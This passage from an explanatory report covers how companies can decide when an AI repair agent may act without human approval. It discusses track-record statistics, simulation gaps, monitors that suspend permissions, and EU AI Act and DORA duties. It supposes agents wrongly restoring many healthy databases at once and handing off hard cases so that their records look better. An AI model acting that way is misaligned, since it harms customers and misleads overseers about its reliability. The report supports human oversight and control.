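| Replay | The agent investigates recorded incidents | Whether it finds a known cause and picks the known repair | What a different repair would have done |
| Shadow running | The agent proposes repairs for live incidents, but people decide and act | Whether it copes with current incidents and incomplete data | The effects of proposals nobody carried out |
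| Injected faults | Engineers break a system on purpose and let the agent repair it | Whether its repairs and its undo work, even for rare faults | Faults the engineers did not think of |
| Supervised operation | The agent repairs the live system after a person approves | The real effects of its repairs, including delayed ones | What it would have done without the person |

A replay stops being realistic as soon as the agent departs from what people did. For example, a recording of an incident in which engineers rolled back the checkout release at 2:20 p.m. can't show what would have happened if the agent had restarted the service at 2:10 p.m. instead. Engineers also have to remove their own messages from the recording, or the agent may read the answer in them.

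Shadow running puts customers at no extra risk, but the results can be hard to interpret. Suppose the agent proposes the same repair as the engineers in 40 of 50 incidents, and that repair works in 36 of them and fails in 4. The agent's repairs in the other 10 incidents might have worked or failed, so its error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28% until someone examines those cases. The engineers should also choose their repair before they see the agent's proposal, because otherwise some of the agreement may be due to automation bias.

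### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent has handled n independent cases without an error. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. A surgeon who has performed an operation 60 times without a death can rule out a death rate above 5%, though the rate could still be 4%.

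The break-even error rates for the checkout restore, calculated for a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong repairs, show how long a track record the agent needs. Suppose each service has one outage a month and one outage in ten leads to a restore.

| Restore | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed | Time with one service | Time with 100 similar services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes only time if wrong | 10.4% | 29 | 24 years | 3 months |
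| Permanently loses orders if wrong | 0.375% | 800 | 667 years | 6.7 years |

Even a good agent will often fail this test. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 23% chance of completing 29 cases without an error. After one error, it needs about 46 cases in total to show an error rate below 10.4%, or about 1,265 to show one below 0.375%.

These requirements are arguably too strict. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule of three is pessimistic, and becomes more so when someone combines several such estimates. The break-even formula takes the expected error rate, not the highest plausible one. If all error rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2), so 8 cases would be enough for the first restore and 265 for the second. A single service would still take about 220 years to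 reach 265 restores.

The requirement also falls if the reviewers are poor. With a catch rate of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the agent needs only about 11 clean cases for the first restore and 300 for the second. This is because the company loses less by removing a review that stops few mistakes, not because the agent is safer. The company might do better to improve the review.

A track record alone may therefore never justify letting an agent make a rare, irreversible repair unsupervised. Reducing the damage from a mistake is often easier than proving that mistakes are rare. If keeping the old database cuts the harm from a wrong restore from 5,000 minutes' worth to 1,000, the break-even rises to about 1.9% and the agent needs 160 clean cases. If the old copy lets engineers recover every order, so that a mistake wastes only time, the agent needs 29.

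### Whether simulation can supply the missing cases

A company can test the agent without waiting for real databases to fail. Its engineers can corrupt a copy of the checkout database, let the agent respond, reset the copy and start again. At one run an hour, 800 runs take about 33 days on one copy, or less than two days on 20 copies.

The simulated runs measure the agent's error rate only on the faults that engineers put into the simulation. Suppose the engineers always damage records at random, but 2% of the real incidents that look like corruption come from an expired encryption key, which makes healthy records unreadable. If the agent wrongly restores the database in half of those cases, its real error rate is at least 1%, more than twice the permitted 0.375%. More simulated runs would not reveal this, because none of them include an expired key.

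Adding the expired key would fix this example, but the simulation could still be missing other things. Krentsel and colleagues think nobody can be certain of closing this model gap. By the same 3/n rule, the company would need about 800 real incidents, all covered by the simulation, to show that fewer than 0.375% of real incidents fall outside it.

However, those incidents don't have to involve the agent. Records from other companies, or from years before the agent existed, also show what kinds of fault occur. Collecting 800 incidents this way may be realistic even when performing 800 supervised restores is not, provided the other companies' systems are similar enough.

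Simulation is also much better at finding mistakes than at ruling them out. One wrong restore in a realistic test may be enough reason to keep the checkpoint. But Krentsel and colleagues accept that certainty is possible for narrow properties under fixed conditions, such as whether a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers correctly. A company could test a rule like "no restore starts until the software has saved a copy of the live database" far more thoroughly than it could test the agent's judgement, because the rule applies whatever caused the fault.

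### How a clean record can mislead

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, gives two conditions for the 3/n rule: the cases must be independent, and the probability of an error must stay constant. Software repairs often meet neither condition.

Suppose a defective type of disk corrupts 20 databases in a week and the agent restores all of them correctly. If it recognised the problem once, it would probably recognise it every time, so the 20 restores may provide little more evidence than one. If 800 clean restores came from 40 such episodes, and all the restores in an episode succeed or fail together, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/40, or 7.5%, which is 20 times the limit the company thought it had established.

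The agent can also make many mistakes at once. If 100 services use the same encryption key, the agent might mistake the key's expiry for database failures and restore 100 healthy databases. An average error rate does not measure this risk, so the company still needs to limit simultaneous repairs, as Microsoft's Autopilot does, however good the agent's record is.

Human review can also make the agent look more accurate than it is. Suppose the agent proposes 100 restores, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers stop 16 of the wrong ones. The agent then carries out 84 restores, of which 4 are wrong. Counting only those 84 gives an error rate of 4.8%, less than half the break-even rate of 10.4%. If the company removed the review on that basis, the number of wrong restores would rise from 4 to 20.

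The company should therefore judge the agent's original proposals, before anyone has rejected or edited them. Engineers may also have helped earlier in the investigation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that an on-call engineer can comment on each of AI Operator's steps and direct its attention elsewhere. Such hints may well lead to better repairs, but a correct diagnosis after one is not evidence that the agent would have found the cause alone. If the agent hands over its difficult cases, its record is also misleading because it covers only the easy ones.

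Even an honestly kept record becomes outdated. If the checkout company replaces its database software, its earlier restores are evidence about a system that no longer exists. A company with 100 services and 120 restores a year could never show an error rate below 2.5% if it relied only on the past year's cases.

Updates to the agent shorten the usable record further, because a new version may be better on average but worse at restores. Three new versions a year would leave 40 restores for each. That is enough if a mistaken restore wastes only time, but far short of the 800 needed if it could do more harm.

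Evidence collected before an update is still useful, so the company should not start over after each one. It could run the old and new versions of the agent on the same 800 stored incidents and have engineers examine only those where the two choose different repairs. If they differ on 20 incidents, the review might take a few days. The comparison has the usual limits of a replay, so a period of shadow running should follow.

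Evidence about the surrounding software stays valid longer than evidence about the model. Google keeps AI Operator's reasoning separate from the gateway that carries out repairs, so the gateway's limits stay the same when the model changes. Tests showing that the gateway blocks traffic drains when there is no spare capacity would still apply to a new version of the agent.

### When to restore a checkpoint

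Google's gateway can bring back human approval for a single request when the risk is high. A company also needs to bring it back for a whole class of repairs when the evidence behind the permission has weakened. That can happen before anything goes wrong:

- A new version of the agent has not yet passed the comparison with the old one.
- The system has changed in a way the tests did not cover.
- A stated assumption has failed, for example because last night's backup is missing.
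- Engineers reviewing past repairs disagree with the agent more often than before.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend writing a monitor for each important assumption that software can observe, and deciding in advance how to respond if the assumption fails. For the checkout restore, a monitor could automatically suspend the agent's permission when a backup is missing, hours or days before the next incident.

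A single wrong repair should bring back the approval checkpoint if the agent's record is short. If the agent was allowed to act without approval after 29 clean restores and its next restore is wrong, the upper limit on its error rate rises to about 15%, above the 10.4% break-even, and approval should return. After 100 clean restores, the same mistake raises the limit to only about 5%, still below break-even. An engineer should still find out what happened, because a mistake with a common cause is likely to recur.

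Someone has to keep looking for mistakes after the company removes the checkpoint. Suppose the agent makes 200 unsupervised restarts and engineers later examine 20 of them at random. If the error rate has risen to 10% and the engineers recognise 80% of the errors they see, they have an 81% chance of finding at least one. This review doesn't delay repairs, so it suits even those too minor to justify review beforehand.

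After a failure, Krentsel and colleagues would have the team preserve the evidence before correcting anything, then return the software to service gradually, with stated conditions for stopping it. Engineers would approve a repair agent's repairs in the meantime, and a corrected agent counts as a new version.

Reinstating human review requires people who can still do it. A company that stopped reviewing restores two years ago may have no engineers who have ever reviewed one. Malesevic and Heiser list manual or automated backup options, and continuity plans for failures of the AI, among Google's principles for autonomous agents.

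### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud computing centres. Recital 55 describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or the health and safety of people and property.

Most repair agents probably fall outside this category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions that must all hold: the system is a safety component, its use concerns infrastructure the Act names, and the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

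The European Commission would classify software that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. It would not classify software that manages trouble tickets, optimises a network or predicts its load as high-risk, because such software has no direct safety function. An AI system that warns of power outages is also exempt, partly because it only informs an operator and does not act. A repair agent does act, so it could not rely on that reason, but restarting a checkout service does not protect anyone's physical safety.

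The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the definition now excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance, service efficiency or convenient automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* also says that the consequences of a malfunction can make a system a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. An agent that repairs the software controlling traffic lights might therefore qualify.

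The guidance could still change. The European Commission published its draft in May 2026, and Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

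If a repair agent is high-risk, *Article 14* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires its developer to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the agent's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the agent. The article does not require a person to approve each action, so an L3 agent could in principle comply.

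The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since the Omnibus, says these rules begin to apply to critical infrastructure on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that replaces the language model inside an older agent would have to consider whether that is a substantial modification.

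The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, places a more immediate duty on banks and other financial firms. They must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their computer systems in a controlled way, including changes made by a repair agent, even if the AI Act does not treat the agent as high-risk. The more detailed rules also call for procedures to assess and approve emergency changes after they are made, which suggests that a bank may sometimes make a repair before reviewing it. A bank that lets an agent act alone would still need to show who approved that class of change and on what evidence.
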